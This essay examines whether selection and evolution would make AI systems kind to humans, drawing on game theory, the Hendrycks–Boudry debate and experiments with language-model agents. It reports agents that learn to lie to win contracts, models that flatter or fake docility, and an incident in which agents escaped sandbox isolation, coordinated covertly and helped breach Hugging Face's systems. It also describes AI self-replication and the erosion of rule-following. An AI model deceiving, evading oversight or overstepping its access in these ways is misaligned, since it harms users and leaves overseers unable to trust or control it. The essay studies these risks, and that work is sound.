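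The theorem is also of limited use for inferring values from selection. It shows that an agent with the right weight will outcompete rivals that behave differently, but rivals that behave the same way do just as well. Among siblings playing the donation game, agents with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 1 all help, and so does an agent that helps out of habit and has no view about what everyone should do. As with the warehouse robots, selection can't favor one over another until the game changes.

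### How an AI would treat its copies and how it would treat people

Suppose a developer runs many copies of one AI and updates them all together. Any change in values then appears in every copy, so a changed copy meets only others with the same change. Assortativity among the copies is therefore 1, and selection would favour values that give full weight to what is best for all of them. If copies changed one at a time, assortativity would be lower, because a changed copy would often meet unchanged ones.

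Assortativity between AIs and unrelated humans, however, is zero, because a person doesn't become more helpful when some AI acquires more helpful values. The table shows what the model predicts in the donation game if agents can tell what kind of partner they have. The last two rows extend the model to cases that Alger and Weibull did not consider.

| Agent and partner | Assortativity | Does the agent help? |
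|---|---|---|
| Full siblings | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half-siblings | 0.25 | No |
| Business-school classmates | 0.39 | Yes |
| Graduates of different schools | 0 | No |
| An AI and a copy updated with it | 1 | Yes |
| An AI and an unrelated human | 0 | No |

An AI that couldn't tell copies from people might help both. If 40% of its partners were copies, helping everyone would gain it 0.2 per meeting (0.4 × 3 − 1). But helping only the copies would gain it 0.8 (0.4 × (3 − 1)), so selection would favour an AI that learned to tell the difference. By the same reasoning, some human kindness to strangers may survive only because our ancestors couldn't always tell who was related to them.

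Despite the zero in the last row, such an AI might still treat people well, because the model leaves out repeated meetings and choice of partner, and either could make it worthwhile to help humans. An AI company that kept only the AIs its customers liked would strongly favour helpful behaviour. But a selfish AI that expected to be replaced for behaving badly would also behave well, so this helpfulness would be reciprocity and wouldn't require any concern for the customers.

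### Agents that don't need to trust each other

Our ancestors couldn't read one another's minds and often needed help from people about as strong as they were. Advanced artificial agents might differ from these ancestors in at least four ways that would make sentiment less useful.

An agent that can copy itself exactly knows its copies' aims, at least when they are made. It doesn't need a general warmth towards others to work with them, and the cells in a body cooperate without it too. Copying could also weaken reputation. If people couldn't tell which of a thousand copies had cheated them, they would have to either let the cheat escape or blame every copy, which would give the copies a strong reason to police one another.

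Merging would remove the need for trust in another way. Two agents with different goals could build a single successor that pursued both sets of goals, weighted by the agents' bargaining power. Neither would then have to worry that the other might break its promise. But the successor would have no reason to care about anyone who wasn't part of the deal.

If agents could inspect each other's code and reliably understand it, they could verify a promise directly instead of relying on emotional signals such as blushing. An agent could then earn trust by showing that it would keep one particular agreement, without otherwise caring about its partner. But if people, and not just other AIs, could see an AI's motives as well as its behaviour, developers could keep the systems that really cared about people and discard those that were pretending.

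Large differences in power undermine reciprocity more directly. If an AI gains *h* from a human's help and loses *c* by returning the favour, it benefits from continuing the exchange only if *wh* is more than *c*. When *h* is 3 and *c* is 1, any *w* above 1/3 is enough. But if the AI becomes so capable that it gains only 0.5 from human help, while *c* is still 1, even certainty of meeting again (*w* = 1) is not enough. A human who can't punish the AI can't change this by threatening it. Frank's mechanism fails too, because an agent that can take what it wants doesn't need to look trustworthy.

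### Why kindness might still be common

Human psychology provides some evidence that real concern for others is hard to outcompete. If people without a conscience left more descendants, we would expect sociopathy to have spread through the population, and it hasn't. People are fairly good at spotting partners who want a deal but don't care about them, and those partners lose out. However, this evidence comes from creatures of roughly equal strength who had to live together. Sociopathy also hasn't disappeared, as we would expect if faking kindness worked as long as few people did it.

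Other social animals also help one another at some cost. Darwin collected many such cases in *The Descent of Man* (1871). A blind pelican on a salt lake in Utah was so fat that its companions must have been feeding it. When dogs surrounded a young baboon in Abyssinia, a large male came back down the mountain and led it away. A small monkey at London's zoo was terrified of the baboon it lived with, but attacked the baboon to save a keeper who was the monkey's friend. Darwin thought that feeding the blind was too rare for a special instinct to have evolved for it, and preferred to explain such acts by sympathy.

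The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum extends the argument to other planets in Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*. Flight evolved separately in insects, birds, bats and pterosaurs, and all of them have wings because there are few ways to fly. He expects the same physical constraints to produce wings elsewhere. He also thinks that mathematical rules of evolution explain why animals live in groups, and that these rules will hold on any planet, since two organisms will cooperate if both benefit. But he cautions that much of the cooperation on Earth depends on family ties, and nobody knows what aliens have instead of genes, so their social lives may be completely different.

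Basic laws might be easier to rediscover than human feelings. Any society whose members can hurt one another and own things has a use for rules against murder, assault and theft, whatever its members privately want. These rules are conventions that let people with different aims live side by side, and many civilisations could plausibly develop them. If "human values" means these rules, they are much easier to arrive at than our tastes in music or our sense of humour.

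However, a society also has to decide whom its conventions protect. Human laws against murder have never covered cattle, and people have justified many atrocities by denying that the victims were fully human. A society of AIs could have an excellent law against theft that doesn't protect humans. The AIs would also have a reason to exclude humans if including them brought no benefit, and so far this argument provides no reason to include them. AI laws similar to human ones would be valuable to humans mainly if the AIs also inherited the idea that humans are persons.

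### Darwin's bees

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience if its intellect became nearly as powerful as ours. When such an animal gave in to a brief impulse, such as hunger or anger, over a social instinct that was always present, it would remember doing so and feel miserable after the impulse passed. Once the species had language, its members could tell one another how to behave, and habit would strengthen what they learned.

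Darwin did not think that all social animals with a conscience would have the same one. If people were raised under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. People raised this way would still have a sense of right and wrong, and might feel guilty about sparing a brother.

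Darwin's idea alarmed some of his contemporaries. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature* recounts how the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for presenting the bees' brutality as moral. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that "a superior bee" would look for a milder solution. Darwin replied in his second edition that human societies had often dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls, so he doubted that the bees would do better. Sidgwick could still be right if enough reflection leads any intelligent creature towards gentleness. But that would need a separate argument, because the selection that produced the bees' conscience does not favour gentleness.

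The bees show how much different circumstances can change what a creature feels it ought to do. Kershenbaum can dismiss the differences between a bat's wing and a bee's as details because both animals fly, but the details of a creature's conscience are crucial to anyone it puts at risk. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that human friendship, romantic love and love of family blurred together into a general goodwill because evolution took shortcuts with brains that couldn't yet solve social problems by explicit reasoning. Aliens who were better at mathematics before they began living in large groups might instead have evolved to recognise exactly how closely related they were to one another. They might form alliances only with relatives or by explicit agreement, and feel nothing for anyone else.

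Kindness helped our ancestors win allies and trust, but an agent could also win them through a long record of keeping its word, or by letting others inspect its mind. *Human Values Are Contingent* compares this to robot arms, which work without blood although every biological arm needs it. The comparison is fair for agents that can use these alternatives, but weaker for agents that can't calculate far ahead or prove what they intend, since they may need something like feelings for the same reasons animals do.

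Even if an agent evolved to care about its partners, many details would remain open, such as how much weight it gave their goals compared with its own, how long it stayed patient with a partner who let it down, and what it counted as cheating. People often become less considerate when they gain power, and a different mind might change in some other situation that nobody thought to watch for. The human versions of these traits reflect our ancestors' circumstances and the kind of brain they had. For example, we may feel others' pain partly because we understand them with the same machinery we use to understand ourselves.

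Accidents of culture also shape values. *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that the Christian belief in the equality of souls played an important part in ending most slavery, and that people might not have reached the same conclusion without it. The paper says it would be sad but not shocking if only about 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. That figure is a guess, and we can't tell from one history how many others would have ended in the same place. But the possibility that our values depended on such accidents is a reason to distrust any argument that assumes universal kindness would develop elsewhere because it developed here.

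### Running human evolution again

If human values came from a particular history, repeating that history might produce them again. Kwa (2022), in *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, proposes this as a backup in case nobody finds a way to put human values into an AI directly, though he gave it less than a 20% chance of being a good idea. Researchers lack the computing power and historical record to simulate all of human evolution, so they would have to find out which features of it mattered for values and reproduce as many of those as they could.

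Kwa's examples of features that might matter include genes that determine the structure of the brain, the ability to learn what others are thinking by questioning them, and the pair bonds that allow romantic love. He thinks it quite possible that fewer than 100 features would achieve at least half the value that humanity's own considered values would. He adds that leaving one item, such as novelty, off a list of human values might ruin a future built from the list. A small change to the process that produced those values might do much less harm, because the process could still produce the rest.

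The mechanisms above suggest that such a simulation would need agents that inherit their traits and live among relatives or in small groups, so that assortativity is high. The agents would need to meet repeatedly, be similar in strength, and have something to offer each other. They would have to be unable to read one another's minds but able to detect signs of feeling that are hard to fake. They would also have to be ignorant enough for feelings to guide them better than calculation, which is hard to combine with the goal of building a very intelligent machine. *Human Values Are Contingent* would add culture and a brain that responds to it as ours does.

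Agents might need special arrangements to develop concern for the weak. Games between equals could teach them to cooperate and to dislike cheats, but wouldn't let the strong practice helping creatures that can't repay them. One suggestion is to assign roles at random, so that an agent might play a human in one round and an animal in the next.

Alger and Weibull's model shows that swapping roles would not be enough to make selfish players share. In one of their games, chance makes one player rich and the other poor, and the rich player can give the poor one money. Suppose they have 90 and 10, and the value of money to each player rises with the logarithm of their wealth. A selfish player gives nothing, even though it is equally likely to be poor next time. A player who gives the other's welfare 1/4 the weight of its own gives 10, and one who weights both equally gives 40, which leaves them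 with the same amount. Selection would favour those weights only if assortativity were equally high, so the designers would have to control who met whom as well as who was strong.

The computing power required is another obstacle. Kwa thinks developers might agree to use such a method if it took three times as much computing power as ordinary training, but perhaps not if it took a thousand times as much. Every shortcut reduces the computation needed but makes the simulation less like our history. If designers replaced genes with a simpler code, evolution with a faster learning method, and the savannah with a video game, they might just be training a neural network to act nicely and hoping that this is enough.

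*Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, a forum discussion, raises the sharper objection that evolution produced human values once without aiming at them, so running it again might produce some other set. Similarly, a gun that has fired one bullet can presumably fire another, but nobody would expect the second to hit the first. How likely different values are depends on where the rerun starts. Starting from chimpanzees would preserve most of the ancestry and brain structure we share with them, and might well produce creatures with values fairly similar to ours. Starting from the first self-copying molecules would preserve almost none of it, so different values would probably be more likely.

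Designers could improve their chances by selecting the last few generations of simulated creatures for cooperation and concern for outsiders, much as people bred dogs from wolves. But the creatures would still be weaker than people and living among equals when the designers judged them. If they were then put in charge of the real world, they would be stronger than people, a situation that neither their evolution nor the breeding had covered.

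## What selection favours in AI systems

People already select among AI systems, whereas rerunning human evolution is only a proposal. Developers keep the models that score well on tests, businesses copy the instructions that work, and customers leave products they dislike. Even researchers who accept that this is a form of natural selection disagree about whether it will produce ruthless machines or docile ones, like domesticated dogs.

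### Variation, inheritance and selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even living things, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three. The table applies the conditions to four things that people change when they build or use AI.

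| What varies | How later versions inherit it | Who selects |
|---|---|---|
| A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training | Developers copy them and train them further | Developers, by test scores |
| The model's design and training data | Developers reuse them when they train a new model from scratch | Developers, by comparing finished models |
| The system prompt, a standing instruction that tells a model how to behave | Businesses copy the text and edit it | Businesses, by cost and results |
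| The product as a whole | Rivals imitate it | Customers, by what they buy |

Hendrycks counts imitating a rival's product as inheritance, though it isn't reproduction in the ordinary sense, because the conditions for selection require only that later versions resemble earlier ones. In his example, Google's Chrome browser spread by offering features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, and Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the technology behind Chrome. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems can also pass on what they have learned, which animals can't do through their genes. Software could go through many generations in minutes.

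None of this settles which traits will spread. Lewontin's conditions hold for wolves, and they hold equally well for poodles.

### Why competition might favour selfish machines

Hendrycks expects the traits that spread to be bad for people. Suppose two companies use AI agents to run their marketing. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it has a few extra options. It may rarely use them, but it will do better when one is profitable, and other companies will copy it. An agent that its owner can't easily switch off has a similar advantage, and so does one that only appears useful, if its user can't check its work.

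Competition would also remove human oversight, because checking an AI's decisions takes time. A company that stops checking after a year without errors will be quicker than one that carries on. Hendrycks concludes that a few careful developers couldn't prevent the outcome, because less careful rivals would outgrow them. He doubts that reciprocity or kinship, which helped make our ancestors kind, would make AIs kind to people.

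He calls the resulting traits selfish, meaning that they lead an agent to spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, kill other males' cubs and so have more of their own, without knowing anything about inheritance. By the same definition, an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish even if it wants nothing for itself. Defining selfishness by behaviour makes his conclusion easier to defend but less informative about final values, which could differ as much as the warehouse robots' did.

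Hendrycks's historical evidence has a similar limit. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Later systems taught themselves and played better, and developers adopted them even though nobody could inspect their reasoning in the same way. Competition evidently can reduce people's control over AI, but this history doesn't establish whether it also favours machines that look after themselves.

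### What the breeders want

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions. But they object that the conditions cover both blind selection and domestication, which are very different, and that Hendrycks's conclusion follows only from blind selection. In blind selection nobody chooses the survivors, so whatever helps an animal survive and breed tends to spread. In domestication, people control which animals breed. Many kinds of dog are gentle and obedient because owners killed the dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding.

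Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated in this sense. People decide which systems to develop and release, rather than leaving them to compete and reproduce in the wild, and will probably weed out those that show signs of deceit or power-seeking. Developers also change designs deliberately, in large jumps, and borrow ideas from their rivals, so the history of AI looks less like the slow branching of species.

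But a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army could breed AIs to kill, much as people bred some dogs to fight. On this argument, then, the character of future AIs depends on what the people selecting them want. That supports the optimist's case, because breeders who want honesty and consideration can at least select for behaviour that looks honest and considerate.

Competition might still prevent the breeders from getting what they want. Boudry and Friederich reply that other dangerous technologies have become safer despite competition. Airlines compete hard for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. Pan Am's security failures, exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards. They acknowledge that AI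 has more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it less well.

Markets select for safety that buyers can see and care about. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers. By contrast, someone whose AI adviser flatters them may never find out, and an AI that helps its user cheat a third party harms somebody who isn't a customer.

An AI that understood how its developers made their choices might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would try this, but reply that the scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but an unselfish agent could also have an instrumental reason to hide aims that its developers would remove. Their case against Hendrycks doesn't address this possibility, because they treat instrumental convergence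 as a separate argument and leave it out of their paper.

### How close AI is to escaping its breeders

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small, contained example of an ecosystem scenario. Parasites evolved in it, followed by other parasites that preyed on them.

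Both sides agree that an ecosystem of capable AIs would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers the main objections to his view, including one about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the process is still selective breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring.

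Müller and colleagues also point out that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur and milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample, since they now play far better than any human and are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because, as he and Friederich themselves observe, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it was trained, and they note that developers are widely expected to build systems that do.

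The two sides also disagree about who the breeders are. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public, so a platform might select models that hold people's attention, and a criminal might select models that are good at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops and dogs without a common plan, and he argues that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one selfish type. He grants that some of them will do harm, as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes to be addictive. His example also shows that human selection doesn't guarantee human values, since a cigarette closely fits a human craving but has no values at all.

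In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (July 2026) argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They don't attribute this ability to evolution, but a system that has it no longer needs people to reproduce.

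Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders relied on outward traits for thousands of years. He also denies that language models really deceive anyone. He argues that a moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring when the trick works, but that the success of a deployed model's lies has no effect on its future copies. This argument is more convincing for a single conversation than for training. If a lie earns a high score because the scorer misses it, and developers strengthen whatever scored well, the lie affects later versions of the model.

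Boudry agrees that people should ban the release of self-replicating agents, but thinks some will probably get loose eventually. Any failed attempt to wipe them out would favour the ones hardest to find, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which tame AIs help hunt feral ones. Regulators would have trouble telling when such a race had begun. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem will be hard to apply until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

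### An experiment with bankrupt calculators

Most of this dispute rests on analogies, but Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran selection on a current language model in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each run, 20 agents worked through 25 rounds of arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

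In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The experimenters then replaced it with a new agent and had Claude write that agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor Claude knew the payment rules, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so none of them could plan to do well.

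In a neutral condition with no money, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Any trend in this condition would have to come from chance or from the way Claude rewrites prompts. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Original lineages left at the end |
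|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| No payments | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The starting agents lost money in both markets. Under the fines, an agent gained 100 for a right answer and lost 400 for a wrong one, so it needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. At 37% accuracy it would lose about 215 a round and go bankrupt in about five rounds. Under the token charge, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, and one that wrote 309 would go bankrupt about as quickly. Selection came to favour prompts with lines such as "Double-check your calculations" under the fines, and ones such as "You are a silent calculator" under the token charge. Agents that skipped the working got most answers wrong but lost less money.

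Accuracy reached 67% in the neutral condition, without any selection, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, this could be chance. If it isn't, selection caused only part of the rise to 94%, and the fall to 10% looks more striking because selection had to overcome an upward drift.

All these agents were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, since the experimenters controlled reproduction. But controlling reproduction protects only the traits that the breeder monitors, so the second market still filled up with calculators that no customer would want. A customer who checked the sums would stop paying, though Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields people can't or don't check an AI's work, and that most real systems limit tokens or charge for them.

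Selection made the agents useless by changing only a short written instruction. The model's parameters stayed the same throughout the experiment, so its own values did not change.

### Traits that travel together

Accuracy fell in the second market even though nobody paid for wrong answers. It was tied to how much the agents wrote, which did have a price. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more also got more answers right, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Language models are generally better at mathematics when they write out their working. Biologists call characteristics that change together correlated traits.

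The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend Darwin's theory beyond biology, shows why selection on one trait moves another. If copies are exact, the average value of a trait *z* changes in one generation by

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *w* is the number of copies each agent leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. The trait doesn't have to cause the difference.

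Suppose four agents use 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens and get 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their answers right. Their owner considers only cost, discards the two most expensive agents, and makes two copies of each of the others. The covariance between copies and accuracy is −20 percentage points and the average number of copies is 1, so average accuracy falls from 50% to 30%. If the four had scored 20%, 80%, 80% and 20%, the covariance would have been zero, and the same decision would have left average accuracy at 50%.

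Selection could affect honesty or patience in the same way. If quick answers tended to come from agents that gave little attention to a user's welfare, a business that paid only for speed would get inattentive agents. Such links could also help people, for instance if selecting for reliability also made agents more honest. Pilgrim and colleagues mention two harmful links that other researchers found in language models. Models that learned to write insecure code also misbehaved in other ways, and training for human approval made models flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

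These links come from the model rather than the market. Tokens and accuracy were almost as strongly correlated in the neutral condition (0.78), where neither affected survival. A mind built differently might change in quite different ways under the same rewards.

### Cooperation and deception under competition

An older experiment suggests that the starting model also matters for cooperation. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had language models play a repeated game in which agents could donate to one another. Over ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived into each new generation, and newcomers wrote their strategies after hearing advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable rise with Gemini 1.5. The ranking hardly matters now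 that all three models are obsolete, but cooperation moved in opposite directions under the same selection rule. Because the experiment had no neutral condition, Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that the models' habits in writing new strategies caused the trends.

Competition can also reward lying. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines, and the client saw only what the agents said about themselves. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. A separate model with access to the private profiles counted the falsehoods.

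When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models won 6% of contracts on average before the rewrite and 37% after it. The share of their turns that contained a falsehood rose from 48% to 63%. Even before the rewrite, 88% of sessions included at least one false claim, compared with 94% afterwards. The win rate rose much more than the rate of falsehoods, which suggests that the agents also learned other ways to persuade clients.

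Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, rival strategies can't displace it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because winning agents weren't copied and no population evolved. Agents told to favour honesty could also do very well. One, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract, although agents told this still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Deceptive strategies did transfer better to new scenarios. In nine of these, the model Qwen won every contract after a rewrite that encouraged deception, and 67% after one that encouraged honesty.

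Changing a model's parameters can have similar effects to changing its instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues report that when Batu El and James Zou (2025) trained agents to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting, the agents also behaved harmfully more often. An audience may value honesty but reward whatever it likes hearing, just as a client presumably wants a capable supplier but rewards one that sounds capable. Agents selected this way can fit people's choices more closely while moving away from what those people value.

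### How later training undoes good conduct

Even if people reward the right conduct, an agent has to keep what it learned when the rewards change. Brennan and colleagues study this with their model, in which each copy must either finish a task or obey a conflicting rule. The fastest-growing lineage splits its copies 80 to 20 between the two actions, matching how often people reward each one.

The split follows from how populations multiply. Suppose a share *f* of the copies finish the task, and each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies. The lineage grows by a factor of *mf* when people reward the task, and by *m*(1 − *f*) when they reward the rule. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors,

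ln *m* + 0.8 ln *f* + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* is 0.8. A lineage in which 95% of copies finish the task would typically be less than a millionth the size of the best one after 100 generations. If all copies faced the same verdict only half the time, and people judged each copy separately otherwise, the best share would be 88%.

The same reasoning applies to whatever people reward. If users rewarded flattery in 30% of generations and frankness in the rest, the fastest-growing lineage would flatter 30% of the time. Brennan and colleagues stress that a badly designed environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct. How closely the copies come to resemble us therefore depends on what we reward, which may differ from what we would endorse.

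Designers could try to assign fixed weights to the task and the rule in advance. But if the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. Brennan and colleagues prefer an agent that keeps count of what people have rewarded in each kind of situation and acts in those proportions. They call this kind of learning "socialization".

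Training that rewards only finished tasks can undo the rule-following an agent learned from people. Suppose an agent chooses between obeying and breaking a rule in proportion to the observations in favour of each, starting with one imaginary observation for each. After people reward it for obeying 100 times in a row, it will break the rule with a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. Its developers then move it to a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, where each round adds one observation in favour of breaking the rule. After 10 rounds, the probability is 11/112, or about 10%, and after 100 rounds it is 50%. If people had rewarded the agent 1,000 times for obeying, it would need 1,000 such rounds to reach 50%.

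More experience with people thus gives proportionally more protection against a complete reversal. But violations can become common long before the agent's usual behaviour changes, as they did here after only 10 rounds. Limited memory makes the problem worse: if the agent remembered only its last 50 rounds, 50 rounds of task-only training would erase everything people had taught it, however long they had spent. Brennan and colleagues found that memory and training targets also mattered in small neural networks, but they don't claim that deployed language models learn in the same way.

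They connect the model to an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly isolated environment, had to capture a "flag" from a target program. The agents found a shared software registry, turned it into a message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Capturing the flag was their only measure of success, and for 30 to 40% of the targets the intended route to it was closed. Some agents refused or held back, and some helped others with no benefit to themselves. Nobody has established how the agents acquired any of this behaviour, so the incident illustrates the danger of task-only rewards but doesn't confirm the model.

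Developers could instead build in an absolute prohibition that later training could not weaken. This would make sense where a single violation would be disastrous, but the agent could never correct a mistaken prohibition. Selection can also work against a prohibition that isn't mistaken. If users even once rewarded only the agents that told a comforting lie, lineages that never lied would leave no copies. To keep the honest agents, developers would have to stop letting those users decide which copies survive.

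## Whether a human-like cognitive architecture would bring human motives

Developers who can't trust users to reward the right conduct might instead copy the human mind. People are often kind, so a machine built like a person might be kind too. That depends on which part of our architecture makes us kind. If kindness comes from the way brains learn, any machine that learns like a brain would develop it without having to be designed for it. But if it comes from a few special drives that evolution gave our ancestors, a machine could learn exactly as we do without caring about anyone.

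### How simple rewards could grow into human values

Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out largely blank and learns from experience, much as an artificial neural network does. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It sends out the rewards that shape what the rest of the brain learns, so that pain feels bad and food feels good to a hungry person.

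Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's "shard theory" explains how such rewards could produce human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles at them. The smile sets off a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke or spend time with the friend. After many such events, the person has a friendship "shard", which influences their decisions in certain situations. In this theory, a person's values are many shards that bargain with one another, rather than a single utility function.

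Pope and Turner think people must learn most of their values because genes can't specify them. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn what a tree is, but before training nobody knows where in the network that concept will end up, so nobody can write a rule that rewards it. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that the same problem applies to the fear of death. A child's concept of death doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening.

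This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reproduce human values, because the part that genes specify may have a short description. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, guesses that our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code to describe, while an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. People have about 25,000 genes, compared with about 100 trillion connections between neurons.

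Pope adds that the learning method is probably simple, because the most capable AI systems have tended to be simple designs on a large scale, and because people can do physics, which a brain specialised for life on the savannah presumably couldn't. This is reasonable evidence about how brains learn, but much weaker evidence about what they find rewarding. In the example of the friend, the smile is rewarding from the start, and the friendship grows out of that. Someone who learned in the same way but got no reward from smiles might learn only that smiling people are more likely to lend money.

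Defenders of shard theory expect small changes in the rewards to do little harm. They imagine someone who grew up with the rewards for spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. This person would be easy enough to live with, since they could have a part of the galaxy full of spiders while everyone else kept small fluffy animals elsewhere. But swapping the rewards for a friend's smile and a friend's tears might be just as small a change to the code, and it would produce a sadist.

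### Whether empathy comes free with learning

Perhaps brains don't need a special reward for other people's happiness. When someone drops a rock on their toe, anyone watching may wince. *Human Values Are Contingent* speculates that this reaction comes from the way our ancestors predicted one another. Brains are hard to predict, but each person had a similar brain to use as a template, so they could pretend to have someone else's beliefs and preferences and see what thoughts followed. On this account, the pretence isn't fully separate from the pretender's own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurts a little. Evolution may later have reused the same mechanism to let people think about themselves.

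Some brain studies are consistent with this idea. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) cites research finding that people who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed more overlap than usual between their neural responses to their own distress and to other people's. People with psychopathic traits showed less overlap in their responses to pain. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the overlap makes people kind.

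Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy is a by-product of learning. A brain can't try every situation, so it guesses how rewarding a new one will be from similar ones it has already experienced. "I am getting a hug" and "Ahmed is getting a hug" are similar, so the brain probably represents them with similar patterns of activity. A brain that has learnt to expect reward from the first should therefore also expect some from the second. On this account, evolution wouldn't have needed to add empathy separately, and may often have had to restrict it, for instance towards rivals.

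In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes (2024) replies that learning would soon remove the spillover. Tofu and feta look alike, but nobody who has tasted both likes feta because they like tofu. Similarly, a person's brain can easily learn that their own meals relieve their hunger and other people's meals don't.

A simple model shows how this would happen. Suppose a child estimates how rewarding a hug will be by adding two numbers, one that applies to any hug and one that applies only when the child is hugged. The child gets a reward of 10 from being hugged. If both numbers start at zero and the child learns only from being hugged, they rise together until each is 5. When the child first sees someone else being hugged, only the first number applies, so the child expects a reward of 5 but gets none. If each such disappointment reduces the first number by a tenth, it falls to about 0.6 after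 20 of them. The child still enjoys being hugged, so the second number rises to make up the difference. The numbers stop changing only when the first reaches 0 and the second reaches 10.

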